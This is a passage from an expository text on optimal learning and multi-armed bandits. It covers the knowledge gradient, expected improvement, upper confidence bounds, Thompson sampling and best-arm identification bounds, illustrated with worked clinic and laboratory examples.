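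$$\nu_x^n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\theta_{x'}^{n+1}\;\Big|\;S^n,\,x^n=x\Big]-\max_{x'}\theta_{x'}^n .$$

The value of an experiment is never negative, because the experimenter can always ignore the result. It is zero when no possible result would change the final choice, even if the experimenter would learn a great deal.

For independent normal beliefs there is a closed formula. Before the test, the new mean of option $x$ is normally distributed around the current mean $\theta_x$, and its variance equals the drop in variance that the test will cause:

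$$\tilde\sigma_x^2=\frac{1}{\beta_x}-\frac{1}{\beta_x+\beta_W}.$$

Let $c_x$ be the highest mean among the other options. If $x$ is behind, the result matters only when it lifts the mean of $x$ above $c_x$. If $x$ is in the lead, the result matters only when it pulls the mean below $c_x$. In both cases the gain is the distance by which the new mean ends up beyond $c_x$. Averaging that distance over the normal distribution gives

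$$\nu_x=\tilde\sigma_x\,f(\zeta_x),\qquad \zeta_x=-\frac{|\theta_x-c_x|}{\tilde\sigma_x},\qquad f(\zeta)=\zeta\,\Phi(\zeta)+\phi(\zeta),$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. Ignoring its sign, $\zeta_x$ is the number of standard deviations by which the new mean has to move before the choice changes. The function $f$ falls quickly, from 0.399 at zero to 0.083 at $-1$ and 0.0085 at $-2$.

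Suppose there are two options and the noise has standard deviation 2. Option 1 looks better, but the experimenter is much less sure about option 2.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current mean | 10 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of the belief | 1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the new mean, $\tilde\sigma$ | 0.447 | 2.496 |
| $\zeta$ | −2.236 | −0.401 |
| Chance that the result changes the choice | 0.013 | 0.344 |
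| Knowledge gradient | 0.002 | 0.575 |

A test of option 1 changes the choice only if the result is below 5, which is very unlikely. A test of option 2 changes it if the result is above 10.44, which happens about a third of the time. In those cases, the mean of option 2 averages 11.67. So the rule tests option 2, even though it looks worse. If the test goes badly, the experimenter still has option 1 and has used only one test.

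### Related options and expected improvement

When beliefs are correlated, one test changes many estimates, and the knowledge gradient accounts for all of these changes. In Reyes and Powell's earlier example, where three options have means of 20, 16 and 22, testing the third changes each estimate in proportion to the difference between the result and the expected 22. A result of 18 would bring the first and third options level at 19.5, so any result below 18 changes the choice. Because each estimate is a straight-line function of the result, the best estimate follows a few straight-line segments, and a computer can calculate its expected value exactly.

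Powell's annotated bibliography, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, describes the method's later development. In 2009, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik extended it to correlated beliefs, and in their experiments this version found good options much faster than the version for independent beliefs. In 2011, Negoescu, Frazier and Powell combined the rule with a linear model of molecules like the chemist's, so that each test is valued for what it shows about how much each fragment contributes.

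An older rule, expected improvement, applies the same idea to tests without noise. Jones, Schonlau and Welch used it in 1998 in an algorithm called efficient global optimization, which searches for the highest point of a function that is expensive to evaluate. If $f^*$ is the best value found so far, the rule scores an untested point by the average amount by which its value will exceed $f^*$, counting any shortfall as zero:

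$$\mathrm{EI}_x=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu_x-f^*,\,0)\big]=\sigma_x\,f\!\left(\frac{\theta_x-f^*}{\sigma_x}\right).$$

For a point whose mean is below $f^*$, this is the knowledge gradient formula with the whole standard deviation $\sigma_x$ in place of $\tilde\sigma_x$, because a test without noise removes all the uncertainty about that point. For option 2 above, with $f^*=10$, it gives 0.763. The true value of the noisy test is 0.575, so ignoring the noise overstates it by about a third. Expected improvement also leaves out what can be learned about other points from a test. Scott, Frazier and Powell proved in *The Correlated Knowledge Gradient for Simulation Optimization of Continuous Parameters* (2011) that the 1998 algorithm is a special case of their version of the knowledge gradient.

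### What the theory guarantees

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik introduced the rule for independent normal beliefs and terminal utility in a 2008 paper. The rule is optimal by construction when one experiment is left, and they proved that it is also optimal in the limit as the budget grows without bound. In some special cases it is optimal for every budget, and for other cases they bounded how far it can fall short of the best policy.

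A myopic rule can be optimal for any budget, as it is with two options and equal noise. The gap between the two means is the same whichever option is tested, so the rule always tests the more uncertain one. Each test of an option lowers its variance by a predictable amount, and by less than the previous test of that option did. Taking the largest drop every time therefore gives the largest total drop, and a larger total drop makes the final choice better on average. Planning ahead would not change any decision, so in the example above, testing option 2 first is right whether the budget is one test or fifty.

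Optimality with an unlimited budget is a weak guarantee, because choosing at random achieves it too. Under normally distributed beliefs, testing an uncertain option always has some value, and that value shrinks towards zero as tests of the option accumulate. The knowledge gradient therefore keeps returning to every option, and the experimenter eventually learns all the true means. Powell's bibliography calls it the only stationary policy (one that ignores how many tests are left) that is optimal both for one test and in the limit, but laboratories have budgets between those two extremes.

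Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, derived a bound for finite budgets by assuming that a test is worth less the more the experimenter already knows. The bound compares the knowledge-gradient policy with the best policy, whose performance is seldom known in real problems. The assumption also fails in some simple cases.

### When the outcomes count too

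The rule adapts easily to cumulative utility. Suppose $R$ experiments will follow the present one, and the experimenter will learn nothing further from them. Each of them will then use the option with the highest mean after the present result, which is expected to be $\nu_x$ higher than the highest mean today. The present experiment itself is expected to yield $\theta_x$. Leaving out the part of the total that is the same for every choice, the score of option $x$ is

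$$\theta_x+R\,\nu_x .$$

In the example, option 1 scores $10+0.002R$ and option 2 scores $9+0.575R$. With one experiment to follow, the scores are 10.002 and 9.575, so the rule chooses option 1. With two to follow, they are 10.004 and 10.149, so it chooses option 2. The weight on learning falls steadily to zero as the budget runs out. Reyes and Powell say they know of no other formal policy with this feature, although the exact policy and Whittle's index also explore less towards the end.

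Sources count the remaining experiments differently. Reyes and Powell multiply by $N-n$, where $n$ is the number of experiments already run. That number includes the experiment now being chosen, so it equals $R+1$. The two versions agree if one more outcome counts after the budget is spent, as it would if the clinic gave one more patient the treatment it had settled on. Otherwise, using the larger multiplier means exploring for one step too long. With two experiments left in the example, it would lead to choosing option 2 first, for an expected total of 19.575, while starting with option 1 gives 20.002.

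Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier (2012) tested this version on problems with endless experiments and discounted outcomes, where the Gittins index is optimal. According to Powell's bibliography, it performed almost as well as the index and slightly better than the best available approximation of the index. They also found it effective on fixed budgets.

### When one test is worth nothing

The main objection to valuing one test at a time is that a single test may be worthless while several together are valuable. Suppose the clinic's established treatment has a known success rate of 0.7, and the new treatment again has a Beta(1,1) prior. One success raises the estimate for the new treatment to 0.667, which is still below 0.7. No single result can change the clinic's choice, so one test is worth zero. Two successes, which have a probability of 1/3, raise the estimate to 0.75. Two tests are therefore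 worth $\tfrac13\times0.05=0.0167$.

| Tests of the new treatment | Value of all the tests | Average value per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 0.0250 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.0267 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.0364 | 0.0036 |
| 20 | 0.0403 | 0.0020 |

Knowing the true rate would be worth 0.045, so as the number of tests grows, the value starts flat, rises steeply and then levels off, roughly in a stretched S shape. Under cumulative utility, the knowledge gradient then scores the established treatment at 0.7 and the new one at 0.5 plus $R$ times zero, so the clinic never tries the new treatment, even with a million patients to come and a 30 per cent chance that it is better.

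Reyes and Powell say that this shape is almost guaranteed when results are successes or failures, and compare judging from one such result to rating a baseball player after a single turn at bat. Noisy measurements on a continuous scale can also produce it. In the example with two options, one test of option 1 is worth 0.0020 and two tests are worth 0.0098, so the second adds about four times as much as the first. Option 2 shows ordinary diminishing returns, since one test is worth 0.575 and two are worth 0.655. A modest surprise about option 2 is enough to change the choice, but it would take a large one about option 1, and a single noisy test can hardly move the estimate that far.

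Economists recognized that information need not have diminishing returns before the problem came up in this field. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the observation to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. Whitmeyer shows that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that one natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere. However, an experimenter's budget is spent test by test, so the number of tests is the measure that matters here.

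Whether returns diminish also depends on what the experiments are for. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, argue that no plausible general rule holds and that researchers have to restrict the decision problem. They study symmetric losses, such as the squared error of an estimate. The first test of option 1 lowers the variance of the belief about its mean by 0.200 and the second by 0.133. Someone who only wanted an accurate estimate of that mean would therefore see diminishing returns from the start, but for someone choosing between the two options, the second test is more valuable than the first.

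### Too many options, and a repair

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, showed that when there are many options with identical priors, it is often better to ignore some completely than to divide the budget equally among all of them. For example, suppose there are 100 options whose true means all have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise in each test has standard deviation 10, and the budget is 100 tests. If the experimenter tests every option once and picks the one with the best result, its true mean is 0.25 on average. Testing only five options, 20 times each, raises that average to 0.48. With only one test per option, noise mostly determines which option scores highest. Frazier and Powell also proved that returns diminish once the experimenter has measured every option often enough.

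Their repair values an option by the best average it can offer over several repetitions. Let $\nu_x(k)$ be the value of testing option $x$ $k$ times before choosing. For normal beliefs, this is the same formula with the precision of a test, $\beta_W$, replaced by $k\beta_W$. The experimenter finds the $k$ that maximises

$$\frac{\nu_x(k)}{k}$$

for each option, and tests the option with the highest maximum. This policy is called KG(\*). It commits the experimenter to one test, not to all $k$, and the next calculation starts from the new state. The repetitions considered should not outnumber the tests left, because a benefit that takes ten tests to obtain is worth nothing to someone who can afford five.

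For the new treatment against an established rate of 0.7, the highest average value per test is 0.0083, reached with two or three repetitions, so the new treatment now has a positive value. Powell's bibliography reports good results for the policy on problems where the S-shape is pronounced. The policy is still an approximation because it assumes that all $k$ tests go to one option and ignores the chance to stop early.

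This can matter a great deal in the original clinic, where the established treatment has a success rate of 0.55. At the start, one test of the new treatment is worth 0.058, and a clinic using the cumulative score correctly tries it as soon as a second patient is expected. But if the first patient's treatment fails, the estimate drops to 0.333. A success would then raise it only to 0.5, so the knowledge gradient is zero and the clinic never tries the new treatment again. With 1,000 patients left, stopping there loses as many as 30 successes compared with knowing the true rate. If the clinic puts the repaired value into the cumulative score, it tries again only when more than 52 patients are still to follow, whereas under the exact policy it does so with 18.

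### Comparisons with interval estimation

The closest rival in Powell's own tests is a simpler rule called interval estimation, which Kaelbling described in 1993. It tests the option with the highest value of

$$\theta_x+z\,\sigma_x ,$$

where the experimenter picks the number $z$ in advance. The score is an optimistic estimate of how good the option might be. With $z=2$, the two options in the example score 12 and 15, so this rule also tests option 2. The form is the same as in Lattimore's formula for the index on a fixed budget, but there the size of the bonus follows from the remaining budget, whereas here somebody has to choose it.

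Wang and Powell compared interval estimation with the knowledge gradient in their MOLTE software under cumulative utility, after searching for the best $z$ on each problem. For seven yes/no problems, their benchmark was the cumulative version of the knowledge gradient, without the repair for S-shaped values. With ten tests per option, interval estimation matched or beat the knowledge gradient on all seven, with a lead of at most 3.6 per cent of the gap between the best and worst options. With 100 tests per option, the knowledge gradient was ahead on five, by at most 1.5 per cent. With 500, interval estimation was ahead on all seven, by between 0.9 and 10.5 per cent. On nine further problems with correlated beliefs and only one test for every five options, interval estimation had the better average on six.

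At the largest budget, interval estimation had a better average than the knowledge gradient on every problem, but beat it in only 26 to 34 per cent of individual runs on each. This suggests that the knowledge gradient usually did slightly better but occasionally did much worse, as one would expect of a rule that can stop testing a good option after a few unlucky results. Jacko also reports that a knowledge-gradient rule did poorly in several scenarios with two treatments.

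Wang and Powell gave interval estimation an advantage in these comparisons by running each test problem many times to find the best $z$, which a laboratory could not do. On one yes/no problem with 20 options, the best $z$ was 0.0007 with ten tests per option, 1.3 with 100 and 2.0 with 500. On a standard test function where the best $z$ was 0.08, whole-number values from 1 to 5 each beat the tuned rule in fewer than 1% of runs. Reyes and Powell recommend $z=2$ as a rule of thumb that often performs well, but they also found that other values can do much better. The knowledge gradient has no parameter to tune. It needs a prior and an estimate of the noise, and scientists often have some basis for both.

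Neither rule did best in every case, and Wang and Powell conclude that no policy is best for all problems. They advise simulating the real problem as closely as possible beforehand and using the policy that does best in the simulation. They also found that published performance guarantees poorly predicted which policy would do best.

### In the laboratory

Yu, Tutunov and colleagues describe current laboratory practice in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery Through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial for scientists. A typical problem in materials science has 5 to 15 design variables, and each experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. The approach is usually called Bayesian optimisation. A surrogate model represents the state of knowledge, most often through a Gaussian process, which extends correlated normal beliefs to every point of a continuous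 range. An acquisition function, such as expected improvement, the knowledge gradient or interval estimation, scores the possible next experiments. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score, updates the model and repeats until it reaches its goal or runs out of resources.

The *INFORMS Journal on Computing* gave a test-of-time award to the 2009 paper on the knowledge gradient with correlated beliefs, crediting it with starting a line of research that continues today (quoted on Powell's page *The Knowledge Gradient*). Reyes and Powell prefer the knowledge gradient for slow and costly experiments, and consider two other popular rules, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, better suited to large budgets.

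They do not expect scientists to follow the scores blindly. In one of their projects, the experiments used molecular probes that attach to different segments of an RNA molecule. The calculation gave one group of probes much higher values than the rest. Some probes in that group were easier to make with the materials already in the laboratory, which the model did not take into account, but the scientists could do so by choosing a convenient probe from the group.

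A more serious difficulty arises when the belief model is a simple curve or line. The most informative experiments then tend to be at the extremes, such as very high temperatures, because points far apart determine a line most precisely. Extreme experiments can be hard to run, and the model is often least accurate there because molecules break down or other reactions begin, so the laboratory learns less than predicted. Reyes and Powell found that the cumulative version helps even when only the final design counts, because the term $\theta_x$ shifts experiments back towards promising conditions.

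AntBO, an antibody-design system that Yu and colleagues use as an illustration, searches for protein sequences that bind strongly to a target. There are too many possible sequences to test them all, and many would be impossible to manufacture, so AntBO maximises its acquisition function only over sequences similar to antibodies known to be practical.

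## The case for guarantees that need no prior

Backward induction, Whittle's index and the knowledge gradient all start from a prior and are justified by their average performance over it. That average is of little use if the prior is badly wrong. Researchers following Robbins instead look for a policy with a bound on its losses that holds whatever the true means are. Robbins's limit on the long-run losses of the two-coin rule was an early bound of this kind, since it holds for any pair of coins.

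The usual measure of loss is regret, the utility lost compared with someone who knew the best option from the start. Let $\Delta_x$ be the gap between the highest true mean and the mean of option $x$, and let $n_x$ be the number of tests that $x$ receives. Under cumulative utility, the regret over a budget of $N$ tests is

$$R_N=\sum_x \Delta_x\,\mathbb{E}[n_x].$$

The true means are fixed numbers here, so the expectation covers only the luck of the results and any random choices the policy makes.

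Robbins's rule loses a roughly constant amount per toss, so its regret grows in proportion to the budget. In 1985 Lai and Robbins showed that regret can grow much more slowly, and worked out the limit. They had to exclude policies such as always choosing option 1, which has no regret when option 1 happens to be the best. They therefore considered only policies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the budget on every problem. Suppose the best option succeeds with probability $q$ and another with probability $p$. When $N$ is large, any such policy tests the worse option, on average, at least about

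$$\frac{\ln N}{d(p,q)}\ \text{times, where}\quad d(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The quantity $d$, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from an option with success rate $p$ build up evidence that its rate is not $q$. For rates of 0.5 and 0.7, it is 0.087. Each tenfold increase in the budget requires at least 26 more tests of the worse option, which loses about 5 successes.

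### Upper confidence bounds

A policy can get close to this limit by treating each option as if it were as good as the results plausibly allow. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002 for results between 0 and 1. It tests every option once. After that, with $n$ tests done in total, it gives each option the score

$$\bar W_x+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_x}},$$

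where $\bar W_x$ is the average of the results from option $x$, and tests the option with the highest score.

The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After $n_x$ tests, the chance that the true mean exceeds the observed average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2n_x\varepsilon^2)$. Setting $\varepsilon$ equal to the second term makes this chance at most $1/n^4$, so the score is almost certainly above the true mean. Interval estimation uses a score of the same form, but here the inequality determines the size of the second term, so nobody has to tune it.

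Suppose that after 100 tests option A has succeeded 48 times out of 80 and option B 9 times out of 20.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bonus | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Score | 0.94 | 1.13 |

The policy tests B. If B continues to succeed 45 per cent of the time, it gets 19 more tests before its score drops below A's. Then the policy tests A, and A's bonus shrinks too. The factor $\ln n$ slowly raises the bonus of any option not being tested, so the policy never abandons an option for good, whereas the knowledge gradient can do so after a few failures.

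A worse option can win the comparison only if some average differs from its true rate by more than its bonus, which is rare, or if twice the worse option's bonus is at least as large as its gap. The second condition fails once the option has had more than $8\ln N/\Delta_x^2$ tests. The 2002 proof therefore guarantees that the expected number of tests of each worse option is at most $8\ln N/\Delta_x^2$ plus a constant of about 4. Regret grows with the logarithm of the budget, as in the limit that Lai and Robbins found, but the multiplier is much larger. For rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the guarantee allows $200\ln N$ tests of the worse option, while the limit is $11.5\ln N$. With a budget of 1,000 tests, the guarantee allows 1,382 tests of the worse option, which is more than the budget. Later versions replace Hoeffding's inequality with a tighter one for yes/no results and reach the limit.

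### Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule of 1933 chooses each option with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. The rule is easy to carry out because the experimenter only has to draw one random value from each option's posterior and test the option with the highest draw. In the example, flat priors give posteriors of Beta(49,33) for A and Beta(10,12) for B. Thompson's rule therefore tests B next with a probability of about one in nine, whereas UCB1 is certain to test it next.

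Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, name UCB1 and Thompson sampling as the two widely used policies for keeping regret low. Thompson sampling uses a prior, as Bayesian methods do, but its guarantees don't require the prior to be right. The analysis holds the true success rates fixed and treats the prior as part of the method for choosing tests. In 2012 Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved that with yes/no results and flat priors, whatever the true success rates are, the regret of Thompson sampling grows at the rate Lai and Robbins had shown to be the lowest possible.

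In their basic form, both rules treat the options as unrelated. The chemist with 100,000 molecules and fifty tests could not finish the first step of UCB1, which is to test every molecule once. Both rules also have versions for linear models, which Bian and Tan describe. These versions calculate the bonus, or make the random draw, for the few unknown contributions instead of for each molecule.

### Naming the best option when the budget runs out

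Low regret requires giving most tests to the leading option, which leaves too few tests of the other options for a reliable final choice. A separate branch of the theory therefore studies best-arm identification, which means naming the option with the highest mean after the last test. The usual measure is the probability of naming the wrong option. This is stricter than terminal utility because it counts a nearly optimal choice as a complete failure.

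Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, described the difficulty of a problem by the gaps between the options. It takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tests to tell apart two options whose means differ by $\Delta$. Number the options from best to worst, let $\Delta_{(i)}$ be the gap of the $i$th best, and give the best option the same gap as the runner-up. With $K$ options, the two measures of hardness are

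$$H_1=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\Delta_{(i)}^2},\qquad H_2=\max_{i}\frac{i}{\Delta_{(i)}^2}.$$

If one option succeeds with probability 0.7 and seven others with probability 0.5, $H_1$ and $H_2$ both equal 200. If six of those seven instead succeed with probability 0.2, $H_1$ falls to 74 and $H_2$ to 50, because those six are easier to rule out. $H_2$ is never larger than $H_1$, and $H_1$ is at most $\ln(2K)$ times $H_2$.

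Their first policy was a version of UCB1 with a much larger bonus. With the right setting, its error probability is at most $2NK\exp\!\big(-(N-K)/(18H_1)\big)$. But the right setting depends on $H_1$, which the experimenter doesn't know. Estimating $H_1$ along the way is risky because if the estimate is too high, the policy explores too little, and it may never test the best option enough to correct for unlucky early results.

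Their second policy, Successive Rejects, has nothing to tune. It divides the budget into $K-1$ phases, tests all surviving options equally often in each phase, and drops the one with the lowest average at the end. With 8 options and 240 tests, the first option to go has had 14 tests, and the last two have 53 each. The error probability is at most

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{N-K}{\overline{\log}(K)\,H_2}\right),\qquad \overline{\log}(K)=\frac12+\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i .$$

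The proof adds up the probabilities of the ways the best option could be dropped by mistake. At the end of phase $k$, at least one of the $k$ worst options remains, so the best option can be dropped only if its average is no higher than the average of one of these. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this, and the phase lengths make the exponent at least $(N-K)/(\overline{\log}(K)\,H_2)$ in every phase.

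Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a policy called Sequential Halving, which drops options faster. It divides the budget equally among about $\log_2 K$ rounds. In each round it tests the remaining options equally often and then drops the worse half. With eight options and a budget of 240, there are three rounds of 80 tests each. The last column below is for one option with a success rate of 0.7 and seven with 0.5, when the policy ranks the options in each round using only that round's results.

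| Round | Options left | Tests per option | Chance that the best option survives the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 0.97 |

Together these give an 80 per cent chance of naming the best option. The best option is most likely to be eliminated in the first round, where ten tests cannot reliably separate 0.7 from 0.5, although it needs only to finish in the top half. In the experiments of Karnin and colleagues, the policy outperformed earlier ones and scaled better to larger problems. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) reports that many other methods now use the policy as a component. It also proves that on some problems the number of tests the policy needs to find a nearly best option does not depend on the number of options.

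Both policies waste some tests by fixing the length of each stage in advance. Audibert and colleagues observed that Successive Rejects keeps testing a hopeless option until the stage ends. They also tried a third policy, which estimates the hardness from the results so far and sets the bonus accordingly. With one setting, it made fewer errors than Successive Rejects in all their experiments, including those they had designed to make it fail, but they could not prove a comparable bound for it.

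### The price of not knowing how hard the problem is

The guarantee for Successive Rejects has a factor of roughly $\ln K$ in the denominator of its exponent, while the guarantee for the policy tuned with knowledge of $H_1$ does not. For a time researchers believed that a better policy would remove it. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that none can. Let $H$ be $H_1$ without the best option's own term. For large enough budgets, every policy faces at least one problem on which its error probability is at least

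$$\frac16\exp\!\left(-\frac{400\,N}{\ln(K)\,H}\right).$$

Constants aside, this matches the guarantee for Successive Rejects on problems where many options are close to the best. The factor $\ln K$ is the penalty for not knowing $H$, about 2 for eight options and 11.5 for the chemist's 100,000 molecules.

The proof uses a set of $K$ problems, each with a different best option. Even an experimenter who knows that the true problem is in this set can't prepare for all of them at once. The bound therefore concerns the worst problem in the set and leaves open how well a policy can do on any particular one. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) emphasises this limitation. Degenne's *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (2023) adds that the 2016 proof covers only policies that name the option with the highest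 observed average. Successive Rejects names the last survivor instead, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. Degenne proves a similar result for all policies when observations are normally distributed.

### The static oracle

The static oracle is a sharper benchmark than $H$. It is an imaginary experimenter who knows the true means but uses them only to decide what share of the budget each option gets. It then runs the tests in those shares, whatever the results, and has to name the option with the highest observed average.

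Suppose the results are normal with variance one, the best option $b$ gets a share $w_b$ of the tests, and a rival $j$ gets $w_j$. The difference between their two averages has variance $(1/w_b+1/w_j)/N$. For large $N$, the chance that the rival comes out ahead is therefore roughly

$$\exp\!\left(-N\,\frac{w_b\,w_j}{w_b+w_j}\cdot\frac{\Delta_j^2}{2}\right).$$

The rival with the smallest exponent causes nearly all the errors, so the oracle chooses the shares that make the smallest exponent as large as possible. The number multiplying $N$ in that exponent is the oracle's error rate, which is the speed at which the error probability shrinks, so a higher rate is better.

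For example, suppose there are three options, with gaps of 1 and 10 between the best and the other two. The oracle gives nearly half the tests to each of the top two and about 0.25% to the third. Its rate is 0.125, compared with 0.083 for equal shares, so equal shares need 50% more tests to reach the same small error probability.

In *Open Problem*, first presented at a conference in 2022, Qin (2023) asked whether best-arm identification on a fixed budget has a complexity, meaning a rate for each problem that no reasonable policy can beat and that a single policy attains on every problem. The answer was already known to be yes for two normal options with equal noise. An oracle that knows the means splits the tests evenly whatever they are, so a policy that doesn't know them can do the same. If the noise differs by a known amount, the best split is proportional to the two standard deviations,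 and again does not depend on the means.

Degenne showed that if a complexity exists, it must be the static oracle's rate. No complexity exists for two options with yes/no results, because the oracle's shares depend on the unknown success rates and no policy can match it for all of them. With normal results, none exists when the number of options is very large, but the proof requires at least about 380 billion. Degenne also showed that when the budget is large, dividing the tests equally never requires more than $K$ times as many tests as the oracle.

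### Why no policy can match it

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, closed the gap between two options and 380 billion. With three or more options, every policy has some problem on which its error rate is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=3}^{K}\dfrac{1}{(1+\sqrt{j-1})^2}}$$

of the static oracle's. For three options this is 85 per cent, so on that problem the policy needs at least 17 per cent more tests than the oracle for the same small error probability. For eight options it is 60 per cent, or 67 per cent more tests. The result covers normal results with known variance, yes/no results and the other members of a broad class called one-parameter exponential families.

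The argument for three options starts with a baseline problem and two changes to it. Let $L$ be a very large number.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $0$ | $-1$ | $-L^3$ | 1 |
| Problem A | $-\sqrt L$ | $-1+\sqrt L$ | $-L^3$ | 2 |
| Problem B | $0$ | $-1$ | $L^3\sqrt L$ | 3 |

Suppose the policy gives the three options average shares $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the baseline. If A is the true problem, there is a small chance that the results look as if they came from the baseline. The policy then tests as it would on the baseline and wrongly names option 1. Only tests of options 1 and 2 can distinguish A from the baseline, so the fewer tests they get, the more likely this error is. Its probability is about $\exp(-N(w_1+w_2)L/2)$. The oracle, who knows that A is the true problem, splits nearly all the tests between options 1 and 2 and has a rate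 of about $L/2$. The policy's rate is therefore at most a fraction $w_1+w_2$ of the oracle's.

If B is the true problem, only option 3 could reveal it, so the probability of a misleading run is about $\exp(-Nw_3L^7/2)$. The oracle has to separate option 3 from two rivals at nearly the same distance, and its rate is about $L^7/(2(1+\sqrt2)^2)$. The policy therefore achieves at most a fraction $(1+\sqrt2)^2w_3$, or about $5.83\,w_3$, of the oracle's rate.

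The three shares add up to one, so giving more to option 3 helps on B and hurts on A. The best compromise is $w_3=0.146$, which makes both fractions 0.854. Adapting to the results does not help, because the errors come from the runs in which the results are misleading. Each further option adds another problem to guard against, and so another term to the sum.

Many procedures in operations research estimate the means as they go and move the shares towards the oracle's. Goldberger notes that reaching the oracle's shares in the long run doesn't guarantee the oracle's error rate. Bian and Tan nevertheless report a policy that attains the best possible exponent for a linear problem that includes ordinary best-arm identification as a special case. The two results can't both be true of the same error probability, and nobody appears to have reconciled them.

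One alternative is to aim for the best worst-case rate relative to a chosen measure of hardness. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama et al., 2022) showed that a policy can attain this rate, but its policy takes too much computation to use. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Jang and Honda, 2025) offers a policy with an explicit formula that comes within a constant factor of that rate.

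### When the experimenter may continue until sure

In the fixed-confidence version of the problem, the experimenter chooses an acceptable error probability $\delta$ and continues testing until the evidence is strong enough. This version does have a complexity, which is the lowest possible expected number of tests for each problem when $\delta$ is small. Garivier and Kaufmann found it in 2016, together with a policy, Track-and-Stop, that attains it on every problem.

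A run of misleading results does more harm on a fixed budget than when the experimenter may continue. An experimenter who may continue can usually correct a bad start with extra tests, and such runs are rare, so they add little to the average number of tests. On a fixed budget, the tests run out before the run is corrected, and the experimenter makes the wrong choice. The error probability measures only how often this happens.

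*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the two versions is nevertheless small. Suppose a fixed-confidence policy needs about $A\ln(1/\delta)$ tests, where $A$ depends on the problem. If the experimenter knew $A$, they could choose the $\delta$ for which the budget is just enough and run the policy once. Since they don't, the paper converts the policy to a fixed budget by trying several values of $\delta$. The conversion divides the budget into stages, starts with a very small $\delta$, and increases it from stage to stage. It accepts the policy's answer as soon as the policy stops by itself.

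With 8 options and 240 tests, for example, the policy could have four stages of 60 tests each, with error probabilities of 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. On an easy problem it would stop in the first stage with a very reliable answer, but on a hard one it would use up those 60 tests and answer in a later stage, on weaker evidence.

The number of tests needed for a given error probability exceeds that of the original policy only by logarithmic factors. This also improves the guarantees for several problems with related options, including those with a linear model, for which fixed-confidence methods were more advanced.

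Balagopalan and colleagues' result is consistent with Goldberger's theorem, although their paper's title may suggest otherwise. Goldberger proves that no policy can achieve more than 60 per cent of the oracle's rate on every problem with eight options. The conversion's guarantee is well below that limit. With 8 options and 240 tests, its exponent is about a twentieth of the ideal exponent $N/A$, and the fraction shrinks slowly as the budget grows. Balagopalan and colleagues state that they do not claim a policy with the best exponent on every problem.

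### Bounds at forty experiments

A Bayesian can object that none of this helps a laboratory with 8 options and 40 tests. If one option has a success rate of 0.7 and the rest 0.5, the bound on the error probability of Successive Rejects is 26, which is useless because a probability can't exceed one. The bound is still 17 at 240 tests and drops below 0.05 only at about 2,800. With eight options, Carpentier and Locatelli's lower bound applies only from about 7,000 tests, and Goldberger's theorem concerns the limit as the budget grows indefinitely. Anyone willing to assume a prior can simulate a policy with exactly 40 tests and see how often it succeeds. For the success rates above, a short calculation shows that testing each option five times and choosing the highest average finds the best one 34 per cent of the time.

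A policy can perform well even when its bound is loose. The large constants come from the inequalities in the proofs, and the policies don't use them. Sequential Halving finds the best of the eight options 80 per cent of the time with 240 tests, a budget at which the bound for Successive Rejects is uninformative. Audibert and colleagues ran seven very different test problems with budgets close to $H_1$. For one of these problems, with 20 options and 2,000 tests, the formal bound on the error probability is 138. Yet the observed error probabilities were all of the same order across the seven problems, and low enough for Audibert and colleagues to conclude that a problem needs about $H_1$ tests.

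Used in this way, $H_1$ is a planning rule that needs no prior. For eight options with equal gaps, about 40 tests are enough if the best option leads by 0.45, and about 200 if it leads by 0.2. The laboratory has to estimate the lead from what it knows about its options. At 40 tests, a credible prior therefore adds information that the bounds don't contain, but the elimination policies remain usable when nobody has one. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) combines the two approaches in a version of Sequential Halving that updates a posterior after every result, uses it to decide which half to drop, and can finally recommend an option it dropped earlier. This version also has a proved guarantee for finite budgets.

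## The case for maximising information with trained policies

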